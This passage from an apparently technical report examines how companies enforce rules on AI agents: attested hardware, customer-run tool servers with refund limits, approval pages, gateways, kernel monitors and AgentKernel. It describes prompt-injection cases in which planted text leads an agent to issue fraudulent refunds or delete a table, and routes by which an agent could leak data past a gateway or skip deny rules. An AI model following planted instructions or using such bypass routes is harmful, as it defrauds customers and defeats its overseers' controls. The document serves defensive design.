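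### Bugs in software that passes attestation

A program can match its published hash and still have a serious fault. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the program that sets up Private Cloud Compute servers. The flaw let an attacker write files with full administrator rights during start-up, and the researcher used it to redirect a server's operational data to an outside machine. Apple's published source code included a function that should have validated part of the configuration, but the function was empty.

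The researcher found the flaw using the test environment that Apple provides for this purpose, and received $150,000. Publishing the software worked as intended, since an outsider found a flaw that Apple had missed. But the attestation did not reveal the flaw, and customers who could not review the code themselves relied on someone else to do so.

### Which vendor failures attestation addresses

Attestation helps much more with some of the five kinds of vendor failure than with others. The assessments below assume that the boundary contains everything it should and that nobody has extracted the chip's keys.

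| Vendor failure | Does attestation help? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Very little | Faulty code produces the expected measurement |
| Intruder | Yes, against changes to the runtime | The intruder can still use stolen logins |
| Insider | Yes, against changes to the runtime | An insider with access to the hardware may be able to forge reports |
| Legal order | Partly | The vendor can still hand over data stored elsewhere |
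| Vendor's own interests | Partly | The vendor can still stop the service or leave features outside the boundary |

Attestation helps least with bugs. Microsoft's bug with confidential emails in Copilot would have passed attestation, because Copilot was running the code that Microsoft had released. Attestation also would not have stopped Storm-0558, which did not need to alter an agent.

Attestation is most useful against secret changes. If an employee, an intruder or a vendor under a court order removed the hook for one customer, the measurement would change, and the customer could refuse to release its passwords. A password already released is safe only while it stays inside the measured software, so the customer should use short-lived credentials and repeat the check before renewing them.

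Attestation also cannot keep an agent running. Forough and colleagues note that whoever operates the machines can slow down or shut off the isolated environment at any time.

### What customers can get now

A company that builds its own agent can already rent attested processors and graphics chips from Google Cloud and other providers. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the market research company IDC in which 18 percent of organisations were using confidential computing in production and another 57 percent were testing it.

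It is less clear whether any major vendor lets customers attest the enforcement code in a finished hosted agent. Forough and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that no end-to-end framework for production agents was broadly established, though private arrangements or newer products may exist. Apple's system comes closest among those described here, but its checks protect the device user's privacy and do not enforce an employer's rules.

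A customer who needs attestation should ask the vendor for the expected measurement, the source code or audit behind it, and a list of everything outside the attested boundary. If that list includes the tool credentials or another route to the tools, a valid attestation report will not show that the hook controls the agent's actions.

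## Enforcing rules at the tools the customer owns

A customer that cannot verify the vendor's code can still control the systems that the code reaches. Errico suggests this fallback for hosted agents without hooks. The vendor still hosts the agent, but the customer runs an enforcement point in front of its own tools, which blocks any request that breaks the rules.

### Tools on the customer's side and tools on the vendor's

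AARM seems to contradict itself about whether customers can enforce rules at their own tools when a vendor offers no hooks. Errico writes that there is "no alternative" and that the customer must push for hooks, and the paper's comparison rates gateways as unworkable for hosted agents. But in its advice on combining architectures, the paper recommends enforcement at the tools in this situation.

The passages are consistent if we separate the agent's tools by who runs them. The gateway in AARM's comparison covers all of an agent's tool calls, so it requires control of the network between the agent and its tools, which the customer of a hosted agent lacks. But to get the customer's order records, the agent has to connect to an address the customer chose, and the customer can put a gateway there.

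| Tool | Who runs it | Can the customer enforce rules there? |
|---|---|---|
| Order database, refund system | Customer | Yes |
| Payment processor, ticketing service | Another supplier, under the customer's account | Yes, if the agent can reach it only through the customer's server |
| Web search, code execution, built-in email connector | Vendor | No |

"No alternative" is therefore accurate for the vendor's built-in tools, but the customer can enforce rules at its own tools without the vendor's help. It can't claim AARM conformance on that basis, because the specification requires a check on every action.

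According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT can connect to MCP tool servers and use them to change data as well as read it, which OpenAI calls "powerful but dangerous". A customer that runs the server can refuse calls to it before they run, without needing a hook.

### A tool server for refunds

Suppose a shop uses a hosted assistant to handle complaints. The assistant may issue refunds of up to $200 each and $2,000 a day in total, and may read up to 50 customer records an hour. To enforce these limits, the shop runs a tool server that offers two operations, looking up a customer and refunding an order. The server checks each request and, if it is permitted, carries it out using the shop's database or payment processor.

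This arrangement avoids several weaknesses of hooks. The server that checks a refund also pays it, so no vendor component can change the amount between the check and the payment. If the server crashes, refunds stop, regardless of the vendor's failure setting. The server can also look up facts itself, such as what the order cost and whether the shop has already refunded it. If it sends money only to the card that paid for the order, an outsider who has not placed an order has little to gain.

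Each tool should offer only narrow operations, because rules are much harder to write for a tool that accepts any database command. *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* (Stevens, 2026) describes an agent that queries Google's BigQuery database through six tools, only one of which can change data. Stevens uses account permissions to keep the agent from using that tool, because checks inside the agent's own process restrain only a misled model. They would not restrain the vendor of a hosted agent, who controls that process.

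The shop must also make sure the assistant can't bypass the server. AWS sells a gateway that blocks every tool call unless a rule allows it, but it can only block calls that pass through it. If the assistant also had a login for the payment processor's website, it could issue a refund there without contacting the shop's server.

### Credentials that are worth little to a thief

The assistant needs a credential to use the tool server, usually a token that the vendor stores. The Model Context Protocol requires a tool server to check that each token was meant for that server. The protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) also forbids the server to reuse the assistant's token at another company's service, or to send the assistant any credentials the server has obtained for such a service. If the shop follows these rules, the vendor's token works only at the shop's tool server, and the key to the payment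 processor never leaves the shop. Someone who steals the token can request refunds of up to $200 but cannot log in to the payment processor.

Errico describes the opposite, a calendar tool with full administrator access to a company's Google Workspace. An attacker who fools the agent can read email and files through a tool meant only to schedule meetings. AARM recommends, but does not require, issuing a short-lived credential for each operation. The customer can test this by requesting a credential for reading and checking that it cannot be used to write.

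A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a credential only if the thief cannot renew it. Many login systems also give the agent's software a longer-lived token for renewals, so the shop needs a way to cancel that token too.

### Limits on amounts and rates

A sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* allows refunds only when the user is John and the amount is below $500. In a related test, AWS submits a $750 refund, which the gateway should deny. Rules like these apply to one call at a time, so they would block a $5,000 refund but allow any number of $190 refunds.

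To enforce the daily limit, the server has to keep a total. If S is the amount refunded in the previous 24 hours, the server allows a refund of r dollars only if

0 < r ≤ 200 and S + r ≤ 2,000.

The lower bound on r prevents a negative refund, which would reduce the total and allow more refunds. A rolling 24 hours is safer than a calendar day, which would allow $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after.

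The server must also check and update the total in one step. Suppose it has paid nine refunds of $190, or $1,710, and two more requests arrive together. If both checks read $1,710 before either adds its own refund, both pass, and the total reaches $2,090. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a prototype that avoids this by updating the quota and recording the decision in a single database transaction. This protection covers only one database, so if the shop ran two servers with separate totals, they could pay out $4,000 between them.

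Dropped connections can also cause a refund to be paid twice. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), if the connection breaks during a reply, the agent's software must repeat the request under a new request number. A server that detected repeats by that number would pay the refund again, so it should check for an earlier refund on the same order before paying.

To limit reading, the server has to count records rather than calls, because one call may return every customer in the database. The announcement of the new Model Context Protocol version (2026) points out that gateways can now meter calls by a tool name in the message header, which is convenient but does not limit how many records each call returns.

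With these rules in place, four attempts to misuse the assistant would go as follows, assuming that the shop has 20,000 customers.

| Attempt | What the tool server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of $5,000 | Compares it with the $200 limit | Refused |
| Repeated refunds of $190 | Adds each one to the total | Stopped after ten, at $1,900 |
| Export of all customer records | Releases 50 an hour | Slowed to 400 hours, or almost 17 days |
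| Sending records already read through the vendor's email connector | Receives no request | Not stopped |

The first three results no longer depend on trusting the vendor's code. They would be the same even if an intruder had rewritten the whole agent runtime.

The limits only slow an attacker down, though. At $2,000 a day, an unnoticed attacker could take $60,000 in a month, so the shop needs an alert when the assistant reaches a limit. Attackers can also use up the daily allowance on purpose, leaving honest customers without refunds until the total falls.

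The limits should apply to the assistant as a whole as well as to each employee. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* explains that each ChatGPT user must link their own account to a custom tool before using it, so the vendor may hold a separate token for every employee. If 20 employees each had a $2,000 daily allowance, an intruder at the vendor could use all their tokens to take $40,000 a day.

These checks can be fast. Wang tested ZeroGate with 4,800 writes to Microsoft's Azure storage service. When each write needed a signed approval at the last moment, 95 percent of the checks finished within 25 milliseconds with one worker and within 334 milliseconds with 32. Getting the approvals in advance cut both figures to around 10 milliseconds, but the whole process took longer on average because prepared writes waited in a queue.

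### Rules that remember earlier calls

Companies usually review an agent's tools one at a time, but Stevens argues that much of the risk comes from chaining them together. Errico's sample rule, which forbids an agent to send outside email after it accesses personal data, targets such a chain. To enforce this rule at the tools, a company must run both the database tool and the email tool. In the agent Stevens describes, the company runs the email tool in front of its own mail system, while the ticketing service's supplier runs the ticketing tool.

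The shop's servers must also be able to link the two calls to the same session. Errico's gateway reads a session identifier from each request, but MCP's July 2026 version removed session identifiers from the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced upcoming support for this version across Claude products. A server that needs to connect several calls now gives the model a label, called a handle, and the model passes it back as an ordinary parameter of the next call.

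The protocol's developers found that a visible handle works better than hidden session state because the model can carry it from tool to tool. It is weaker for enforcement because the model or the vendor can omit the handle or supply one from a session that never accessed personal data. The shop could refuse any outside email without a handle, but it could not reliably detect a swapped one.

Tying the rule to something the shop can verify, such as the token's account, is safer. Once an account has read personal data, the email tool could refuse messages from it to outside addresses for the rest of the day. This would block some legitimate messages. It would also fail against an intruder at the vendor who read the data with one employee's token and sent it with another's. To stop that, the shop would have to apply the rule to all the assistant's accounts together, but then an assistant that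 reads customer records all day could hardly ever send outside email.

### The confused deputy

Limits cannot catch every fraudulent refund. Each of the ten $190 refunds came with a valid token and was within the rules, but all ten may have been fraudulent. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that someone tricks into misusing its authority.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named the problem after an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler and choose a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory contained the company's billing records. A user chose the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

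The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. According to Hardy, the fault arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and had no way to indicate which one it was using.

An agent is even easier to confuse because anyone whose text it reads can try to direct it. In one of Errico's examples, an agent with write access to a database reads an error message that recommends deleting a table. The agent follows the advice, and the database accepts the command because the credentials are genuine. In the shop, a customer could write in a complaint that company policy guarantees $190 back on every order. If the assistant believes this, the tool server receives a refund request with a real order number, a valid token and an acceptable amount.

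Kaul and colleagues define such an attack as an action that the site accepts as valid but that falls outside what the agent's owner intended. A token can establish only that the site should accept the action as valid. They note that a check on the refund limit cannot determine whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval or the customer's consent. The shop can turn some of these expectations into rules, such as requiring a returned parcel before a refund, but it can't write a rule for every case in which a refund would be inappropriate.

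Hardy proposed replacing general permissions with capabilities. A capability identifies an object and grants access to it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for a file instead of the file's name, and nobody could have passed on a capability for the billing file without having one.

The shop's own ticketing system could similarly issue the assistant a credential for a single order when an employee opens a complaint about it. Planted text in the complaint might still lead the assistant to issue an undeserved refund on that order, but it could not affect anyone else's. This works only if the employee's action triggers the credential, because an assistant that could request one for any complaint would in effect have general permission.

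The tool server can become a confused deputy too, because it holds the key to the payment processor and acts on requests from others. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that attackers can exploit servers that act as proxies in this way.

### Approval outside the vendor's interface

A person can judge whether a refund is justified, so the shop might require an employee's approval for any refund above $200. The vendor's own approval prompts are not a safe way to get that approval. In ChatGPT's workspace agents, for example, the person who builds an agent decides when an action needs a user's approval, but OpenAI's software shows the prompt. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or made the prompt misstate the action that would run. A compromised vendor could also skip the prompt and report that the employee had agreed.

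MCP's URL mode, introduced in November 2025, lets a tool server send the user to a web page outside the agent's interface. The shop could use it to approve a $350 refund as follows.

1. The assistant requests the refund. The tool server saves the exact request but pays nothing.
2. The server replies with the address of a page on the shop's own website.
3. The vendor's application shows the employee the full address and opens it in a browser with the employee's consent. The protocol forbids the application to open it in a way that exposes the page's content or the employee's input.
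4. The employee logs in to the shop's website. The page shows the order, the amount and the card, all from the shop's records, and the employee approves the refund.
5. The server checks that the approval matches the saved request, marks the approval as used, and pays.

The approval goes directly from the employee's browser to the shop, so the vendor cannot forge it by sending a message. After step 3, the vendor's application also sends the server a reply of "accept", which under the Model Context Protocol means only that the user agreed to open the page. If a developer mistakenly made the server treat that reply as approval, the vendor could forge approvals again.

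A vendor could refuse to show the page, but then the shop would not pay the refund. Some applications do not support URL mode, and the protocol does not allow servers to use it with them. AWS supports it in its gateway. If a shop's vendor does not support it, the shop could list pending refunds on an internal page that employees check, without any help from the vendor.

The approval must apply only to the exact action that the employee saw. In one of Wang's examples, a system approves a refund of 40 units, and the agent then requests 30 for the same order. Even this smaller refund needs a new approval, because the gate checks only whether the request matches what was approved, not whether a difference is safe. *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) uses a single hash to bind each approval to the employee, the task, the ticket and the exact parameters, including an email's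 recipients. The employee must also sign in again shortly before approving. Even with these precautions, Stevens lets the system send approved replies only if they contain no customer data. Replies with account data remain drafts for an employee to send.

The server also has to check who opened the page. The protocol's documentation describes an attacker, Alice, who starts to connect an outside account to a tool server and sends the link to a colleague, Bob. Bob completes the login, thinking the connection is his own, and the server gives Alice access to Bob's account. A refund page with the same flaw would let an attacker send the link to whichever colleague approves requests most readily.

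Employees asked to approve too many requests stop reading them. Errico reports that reviewers of fast-working agents tend to approve automatically or give up on oversight. That is a good reason to control refunds under $200 with limits and require an employee's approval only for larger ones. AARM recommends refusing the action if nobody responds in time.

### What the customer's tools cannot see or take back

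The tool server receives the request for a refund but not the conversation that led to it. If an employee asks the assistant to look up one customer and it looks up 40, the server receives 40 permitted lookups. Errico would prefer to send the user's original request to the gateway at the start of the session. MCP's July 2026 version no longer has an opening exchange, so the user's request would probably have to accompany each call.

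The vendor's software would also have to supply the request. If the vendor is honest, its copy would help the server notice that planted instructions had diverted the assistant, but a compromised vendor could make up a request that justified the action. The shop is better off with records it holds itself. If the complaint is in the shop's own ticketing system, the server can compare a lookup with the complaint without relying on the vendor's account.

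The fourth attempt in the refund example succeeds because the server has no control over a record after returning it. The record is then in the vendor's service, and the assistant can send it through the built-in email connector without contacting the shop again. The shop could offer its own email tool and turn the connector off, but it would then depend on the vendor to honour that setting. Data can also leave in other ways, such as in a web search, and the shop cannot recall data that has left.

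The shop should therefore assume that everything the assistant reads may leak, and treat the limit of 50 records an hour as a limit on how fast records can be lost. Returning less data helps more than a stricter rule about email, because the assistant cannot send data it never receives. The lookup tool could leave out addresses and card details, or it could check for itself whether an order qualifies for a refund and return only yes or no. Some tasks need the full record, and for those the shop can only run the agent elsewhere or withhold the data.

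### Whether a bought gateway is just another vendor to trust

Many customers would buy a gateway from another company rather than write one. AWS promises that its gateway checks every action that passes through it, outside the agent's own code, but customers have to trust AWS for that just as they would trust an agent vendor for its hook. Errico warns that an attacker who compromises the enforcement system defeats all of AARM's guarantees.

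The objection matters more if the gateway stores the shop's payment key. If the gateway only filters requests and the shop's own server behind it keeps the key, a forbidden refund requires someone to make the agent request it and the gateway to let it through. But if the gateway stores the key, the gateway company or an intruder there could empty the shop's account through refunds without involving the agent, so the shop should at least set a spending cap at the payment processor.

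A bought gateway increases the risk of leaking confidential data, even if it only filters. Both companies handle every record the assistant reads, and either can leak it. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a breach in a year, and the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1 in 500. A shop that worries mainly about secrecy may reasonably decide against a gateway, while one that worries mainly about unauthorised payments may well benefit.

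The two companies may also share weaknesses. If the agent's vendor runs its service on Amazon's cloud, a failure at Amazon could affect both the agent and the AWS gateway.

A customer with a few simple rules can avoid the second vendor by writing its own tool server. The shop's refund rules are a few comparisons and a running total, so they are small enough to test and analyse fully, as Anderson required. The server can also meet Anderson's other conditions, because it runs on the shop's machines, where the vendor cannot alter it, and every refund has to pass through it as long as the payment key is nowhere else. The shop still depends on its own administrators, its cloud provider and the payment processor, as it did before it had an agent.

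## Running the agent, and sometimes the model, on the customer's side

A gateway in front of the customer's tools cannot stop a hosted agent from using the vendor's tools, because the vendor runs the software that turns the model's text into actions. The customer can instead run this software, called the agent runtime, and buy only the model's output. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), the customer can run the model too.

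The table shows what the model's supplier could still do in each case. It assumes that the customer controls the runtime's code and machines and keeps the tool credentials there.

| What the supplier could do | Hosted agent | Customer runs the runtime | Customer runs the runtime and the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act with the customer's credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Skip the customer's check | Yes | No | No |
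| Read the prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change the model's answers | Yes | Yes | Only through training, before the download |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Yes | No |

### Buying only the model's output

Suppose a company runs a sales assistant on its own runtime. The runtime sends the vendor the user's request and a description of the available tools, and the vendor returns text that may contain a tool call. The runtime checks the call against the company's rules, carries it out with credentials that the vendor never receives, and sends the result back to the vendor as new input.

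An intruder at the vendor might replace the model's answer with a call to email the customer list to a stranger. That call is only text until the runtime executes it, and the runtime has to refuse it, just as it would if a planted instruction had misled the model. AARM already treats the model as untrusted, so a customer whose enforcement is good enough for prompt injection is also fairly well protected against forbidden actions from a compromised model vendor.

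Rules about actions don't prevent every kind of harm. The vendor still receives every sales figure that the runtime puts in a prompt. It could also return a summary with false figures, and the runtime would email it to the leadership team because the rules allow those recipients. The company can remove names and account numbers from prompts before sending them, but it still has to send the facts the model needs for the task.

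Some vendors also offer to run web search or code on their own servers as part of the model service. A company that turns these features on depends on the vendor again for those actions.

Many hosted agents have no version that customers can run themselves. A company cannot download Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, so it would have to build a replacement or adapt an open-source agent. It would probably lose some of Copilot's integration with Office and would also become responsible for the runtime's bugs, which may not be worthwhile for a company with few engineers.

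### Three places to put the check

A customer that runs the agent can use the three architectures that Errico rules out for hosted agents.

A customer that runs the agent can route all of its tool traffic through a protocol gateway, which sits between the agent and its tools. The only change to the agent's code is the address where it looks for tools. The gateway receives the full parameters of each call and can check them against the format the tool declares. It does not receive the user's request or the model's reasoning unless the runtime passes them on. It also misses anything the agent does outside the tool protocol, such as running a shell command or connecting directly to a database.

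SDK instrumentation puts the check inside the agent's runtime. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, can call the customer's code whenever a tool starts or finishes. The check can use the user's request, the whole conversation, the agent's memory and any reasoning the framework exposes. It can also estimate how far the agent has drifted from its task by measuring the distance between embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) of the request and the proposed action. But it covers only the functions that developers connect to it, so a tool added later may have no check.

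The kernel monitor runs in the core of the operating system, which handles every attempt by a program to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator attach small checking programs there. These check the agent and anything it starts, regardless of which framework or tool made the request. An attacker would have to break the kernel or get the agent to run on another machine to avoid them.

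Errico rates resistance to bypass as medium for SDK instrumentation, high for a gateway and very high for a kernel monitor. The order is reversed for how well each can interpret an action. These ratings are judgements about the designs, not measurements, but an example shows why they are plausible. Suppose a planted instruction makes the sales assistant try to leak the customer list, and nothing else restricts its network access.

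| Route out | Gateway | SDK instrumentation | Kernel monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email tool behind the gateway | Checks recipient and text | Checks recipient and text | Detects a connection to the gateway |
| An email library that the agent's code calls directly | Misses it | Checks it if a developer connected that function | Detects a connection to a mail server |
| A script that the agent writes and runs | Misses it | Checks the command that starts the script, but not what the script does next | Detects the script's connection |

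### Why a kernel monitor needs a partner

The kernel monitor detects all three attempts but may not recognise any of them as a leak. It can detect that a program is trying to send data to a certain address, but encryption usually hides the data, and the kernel has no record of what the user asked for.

The same problem arises with deletions. A user might ask the agent to clean up some test data, or a planted instruction might make it delete customer records from the same database. In both cases, the kernel may handle very similar connections carrying similar amounts of encrypted data. A fixed rule can allow or forbid connections to that database, but it can't allow the requested deletion while blocking the malicious one.

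Errico therefore does not count a kernel monitor alone as an AARM system. The monitor can enforce absolute prohibitions, such as blocks on a known malicious address or a sensitive folder. Rules that depend on the session's history or the user's intent need a gateway, SDK instrumentation or a vendor's hook to supply the missing information.

A simple kernel rule can make a gateway much stronger, however. If the kernel lets the agent and everything it starts connect only to the gateway, the email library cannot reach a mail server and the script cannot reach a website. Any data they send out must then go through a tool call, which the gateway can read. The runtime also needs a connection to the model vendor, and the rule should let only the runtime use it, so that scripts cannot send data out that way.

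For companies that run their own agents, Errico suggests SDK instrumentation as the main control, a gateway for tools that use a standard protocol, and a kernel monitor as a backstop. The same policy engine can serve all three. A company that rents managed servers may have to do without the kernel monitor, because the cloud provider controls the host.

*Kairos* (2026) describes a more complete form of confinement. It puts the model, tools, memory and any programs they start inside one isolated environment, with a small, fixed set of channels for files, network traffic and control. A monitor outside the environment handles everything that crosses those channels, whether it comes from a tool call or a script. The design aims to guarantee that every effect passes through the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that effects the monitor refuses are never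 observable outside the environment.

These guarantees are meant to hold even if the agent is fully hostile, provided that the isolation, the monitor and the host work correctly. They also hold regardless of the monitor's rules, so they do not help if those rules are wrong. For example, if the rules permit the outside email, the monitor will release the customer list.

Another approach gives the operating system more information about the task. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent declare policies, such as running tests before saving a change to a project, and enforces them in the kernel. When the kernel blocks an action, the agent receives an explanation it can act on instead of a system error. The system improved compliance, including on indirect routes that checks on tool calls miss, and slowed the work by 1.9 to 8.4 percent.

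That is useful for keeping a well-meaning agent on track. It is less useful against prompt injection, because an agent that has accepted planted instructions is a poor source of policy. The customer would still need fixed rules that the agent cannot loosen.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) separates the data owner's rules from those of the agent's builder. The owner sets an outer limit on access, which the builder can narrow for a particular agent but cannot widen. The paper's example is an agent that summarises issues from one engineering project but whose credential can read many. A check runs between the agent and the tool's server, where the agent cannot interfere with it. Because the check examines the tool's response as well as the request, it can keep data from the other projects out of the model's input, and so keep the model's vendor from receiving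 it.

### A vendor's coding agent on a company laptop

A customer can run software on its own machine without controlling enforcement. Programmers commonly use agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex on their own computers to edit files and run commands. All three offer hooks that let a company's script approve or refuse a command before it runs.

The vendor's program calls the company's script. When Claude Code proposes a command, it also checks the command against the company's filters, starts the script if they match, reads the result, and stops if the script refuses. A company that relies on this hook alone trusts Anthropic's code much as a Copilot Studio customer trusts Microsoft's, even though it owns the laptop.

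Agentic Software Engineering's *Hooks*, a guide for developers, explains that these hooks are attractive because they receive the session identifier, the working folder, the tool's input and often the whole transcript. The guide revises advice from a year earlier, which was to inspect the traffic between the agent and the model instead, because so much now happens inside the agent's own environment, including reading and editing local files. That traffic may still contain the commands the model proposes, but it doesn't prove what the program on the laptop did.

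The same guide warns that the hooks fail open and are therefore "not really suitable for the mandatory enforcement of policies", though it recommends them for logging and catching mistakes. Each vendor also uses its own format for settings and replies, so a company using coding agents from three vendors has to maintain three versions of every rule. Any of these versions can easily go wrong, as in the Patchwork fault, where Claude Code ignored denials in the wrong format.

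Faults in the vendor's own code have had similar effects. The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes a flaw disclosed in March 2026 that made Claude Code silently skip users' deny rules for certain complex commands. Anthropic's codebase already contained a corrected component, but customers had not received it. A month earlier, the security company Check Point disclosed flaws that let a malicious software project use the hook settings to attack the developer who opened it. The newsletter's author works for Zenity, which sells enforcement products for agents, but describes hooks as one layer of defence that attackers will sometimes get past.

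On its own laptop, a company can run Claude Code under a restricted user account, limit its network access, or attach a kernel monitor, which it cannot do with a hosted agent. If the laptop's network rules block the production database, Claude Code cannot reach it even when it fails to apply one of its own deny rules. A company that sets up none of these controls gains little protection from running the agent on its own laptop.

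### A policy library inside the agent's process

A company that writes its own agent does not depend on the vendor's hook, but it can still put its check where it is open to tampering. If the check is a policy library loaded into the agent's process (a running program with its own area of memory), other code in that process can change the library's rules, because it can generally change anything in that memory.

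Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software for companies that build agents, has a policy engine of this kind. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) quotes the toolkit's description of itself as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". The engine and the agent share a process, so code that takes over the agent could alter the rules or call a tool without checking them. The part of the toolkit that verifies agents' identities can run outside the process.

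This risk depends on what the agent can do. If its only tools look up sales figures and send email, planted instructions give it no obvious way to rewrite the process's memory, and a library may be adequate. The risk is much greater if the agent runs code it has written, or if developers load other people's tools into the same process. But the library is easy to install and fast. Resilient Cyber puts the engine's delay at less than a millisecond.

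The toolkit also includes the Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft introduced so that teams wouldn't have to rewrite the same rules for every agent framework. It defines eight points at which the runtime can request a policy decision: at startup and shutdown, on the user's input and the final output, and before and after each model call and tool call. The policy can allow the action, allow it with a warning, deny it or escalate it. In Microsoft's example, the same policy file stops an email agent from writing to outside recipients in both a Python program and a Node program.

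The specification requires the action to be blocked if the policy engine fails. But the runtime still has to request each decision, send an accurate snapshot of the session and carry out the verdict. A customer relies on a vendor's hook for the same things, but here the company's own developers can inspect and correct the runtime.

### AgentKernel and the need for a cooperative runtime

Zou and colleagues propose AgentKernel as a stronger alternative. The agent would reach the model, its tools and its stored memory only through three interfaces controlled by a security layer. This layer would also hold the agent's private signing key, so a compromised agent could not copy it.

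When several policies apply, AgentKernel permits only what all of them allow:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

Here S_dev is the set of actions that the developer allows, S_ops the set that the company operating the agent allows, and S_ctx the set that the current context allows. The agent may take only actions that are in all three sets, so a careless policy from one party cannot override a stricter one from another. Suppose the developer of the sales assistant allows reading, writing and outside email, and the company allows reading and outside email. Once the session has read personal data, the context allows only reading and writing. The agent may then only read.

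AgentKernel also combines a check that interprets tool calls with a kernel monitor. Before a tool runs, the security layer works out which files and network addresses the call should need. The operating system's kernel then restricts the tool, and any program it starts, to that list. A malicious tool that requested access to one file could not secretly open another.

AgentKernel's design is persuasive, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works. Zou and colleagues state that testing of its speed and security under realistic workloads "is pending", and they have not checked its security properties by machine. They compare it with six other systems, but the ratings are their own judgements, based on public documentation and code.

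The trusted part of the system is also large. It includes the operating system's kernel, a remote registry of agents and, in the current design, language models that help decide what is safe. This falls far short of Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. Zou and colleagues partly acknowledge this by listing the size of the trusted base among the open problems.

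AgentKernel can also run as a library inside the agent, as a gateway or as a companion process, provided that the agent has no other route to its resources. The library version would share the agent's process, so it seems open to the AgentKernel paper's own criticism of Microsoft's toolkit, at least until the rules reach the kernel. A customer that chose AgentKernel for its separation would need to run it outside the agent's process and remove any old passwords or direct connections that the agent could use to bypass it.

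*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* depends on the runtime in a similar way, as the paper acknowledges: "The architecture assumes runtime cooperation." It calls for a policy engine that can intervene at seven points in the agent's work, starting when the agent forms a plan. The engine could then reject a plan to read personal data and email it outside the organization before either step begins. Every runtime allows intervention just before a tool call, but few expose the plan. An engine with access only to tool calls covers one of the seven points.

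In the paper's tests, the policy engine took an average of about 5 to 15 microseconds per decision with a 32-clause policy, and it correctly computed the permissions in all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains. But the tests simulated the agent and the systems that enforce the decisions, so they are not evidence that a real runtime would consult the engine every time. A company that runs an open-source agent can add the missing enforcement points itself, but a company that uses a vendor's closed program has to wait for the vendor to add them, even if the program runs on the company's own servers.

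### Running the model as well

With all of these controls, the model vendor can still read prompts, change answers and end the service. Running downloaded weights removes those powers because the customer's machines process the prompts, the weights stay the same until the customer replaces them, and the developer cannot switch off a copy it does not run.

A model running on the customer's own server still needs the same enforcement around it, because a planted instruction can mislead it there just as it can at a vendor. The runtime has to check each proposed action.

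Airbnb is one company that uses downloaded weights at scale. It told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and has paid none.

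Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) specifies, however, that the models Airbnb uses run on the infrastructure of a US-based service provider. Alibaba therefore has no direct access to the conversations, but the provider may have some access unless Airbnb has protected them in another way, such as with attested hardware. Airbnb still has more freedom than it would with a closed model, because it could take the same weights to another provider.

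A company that downloads a model's weights can still find it hard to switch to another model. The developer of one Chinese model could not force the delivery company DoorDash to stop using it, but DoorDash told the committees that replacing the model, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months.

### The cost of running a large model

The strongest open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. If each parameter takes half a byte, the weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. A server with eight 192-gigabyte graphics chips has about 1.54 terabytes, which leaves little room for the conversations the model is processing. At one byte per parameter, the weights would need two such servers. Many tasks need only a much smaller model, which may fit on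 a single chip.

The cost per task of running a model in-house depends on how busy the hardware is. Suppose a company would pay $60,000 a month for servers and the staff to run them, or 5 cents per task to a model vendor. (These figures are invented.) The costs are equal at 1.2 million tasks a month, or 40,000 a day. A company with 2,000 tasks a day would pay the vendor $3,000 a month, so running its own model would cost twenty times as much. A company with 80,000 tasks a day would halve its bill by running its own model, as long as the same servers could handle the load.

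Companies can also rent an open-weight model from a hosting service and pay by use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader at 60 percent of the price. But the host receives the customer's prompts and could change the answers. Renting is therefore a better fit for a customer worried about losing access to a model than for one worried about confidentiality.

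### How far open-weight models are behind

The customer may also have to accept a less capable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, it finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests.

On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, a level that a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. A customer that rules out Chinese models therefore falls about three months further behind.

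The number of days a model is behind grows daily until a better one appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. A company that downloads a model and keeps it for two years should expect to fall much further behind than the headline figure.

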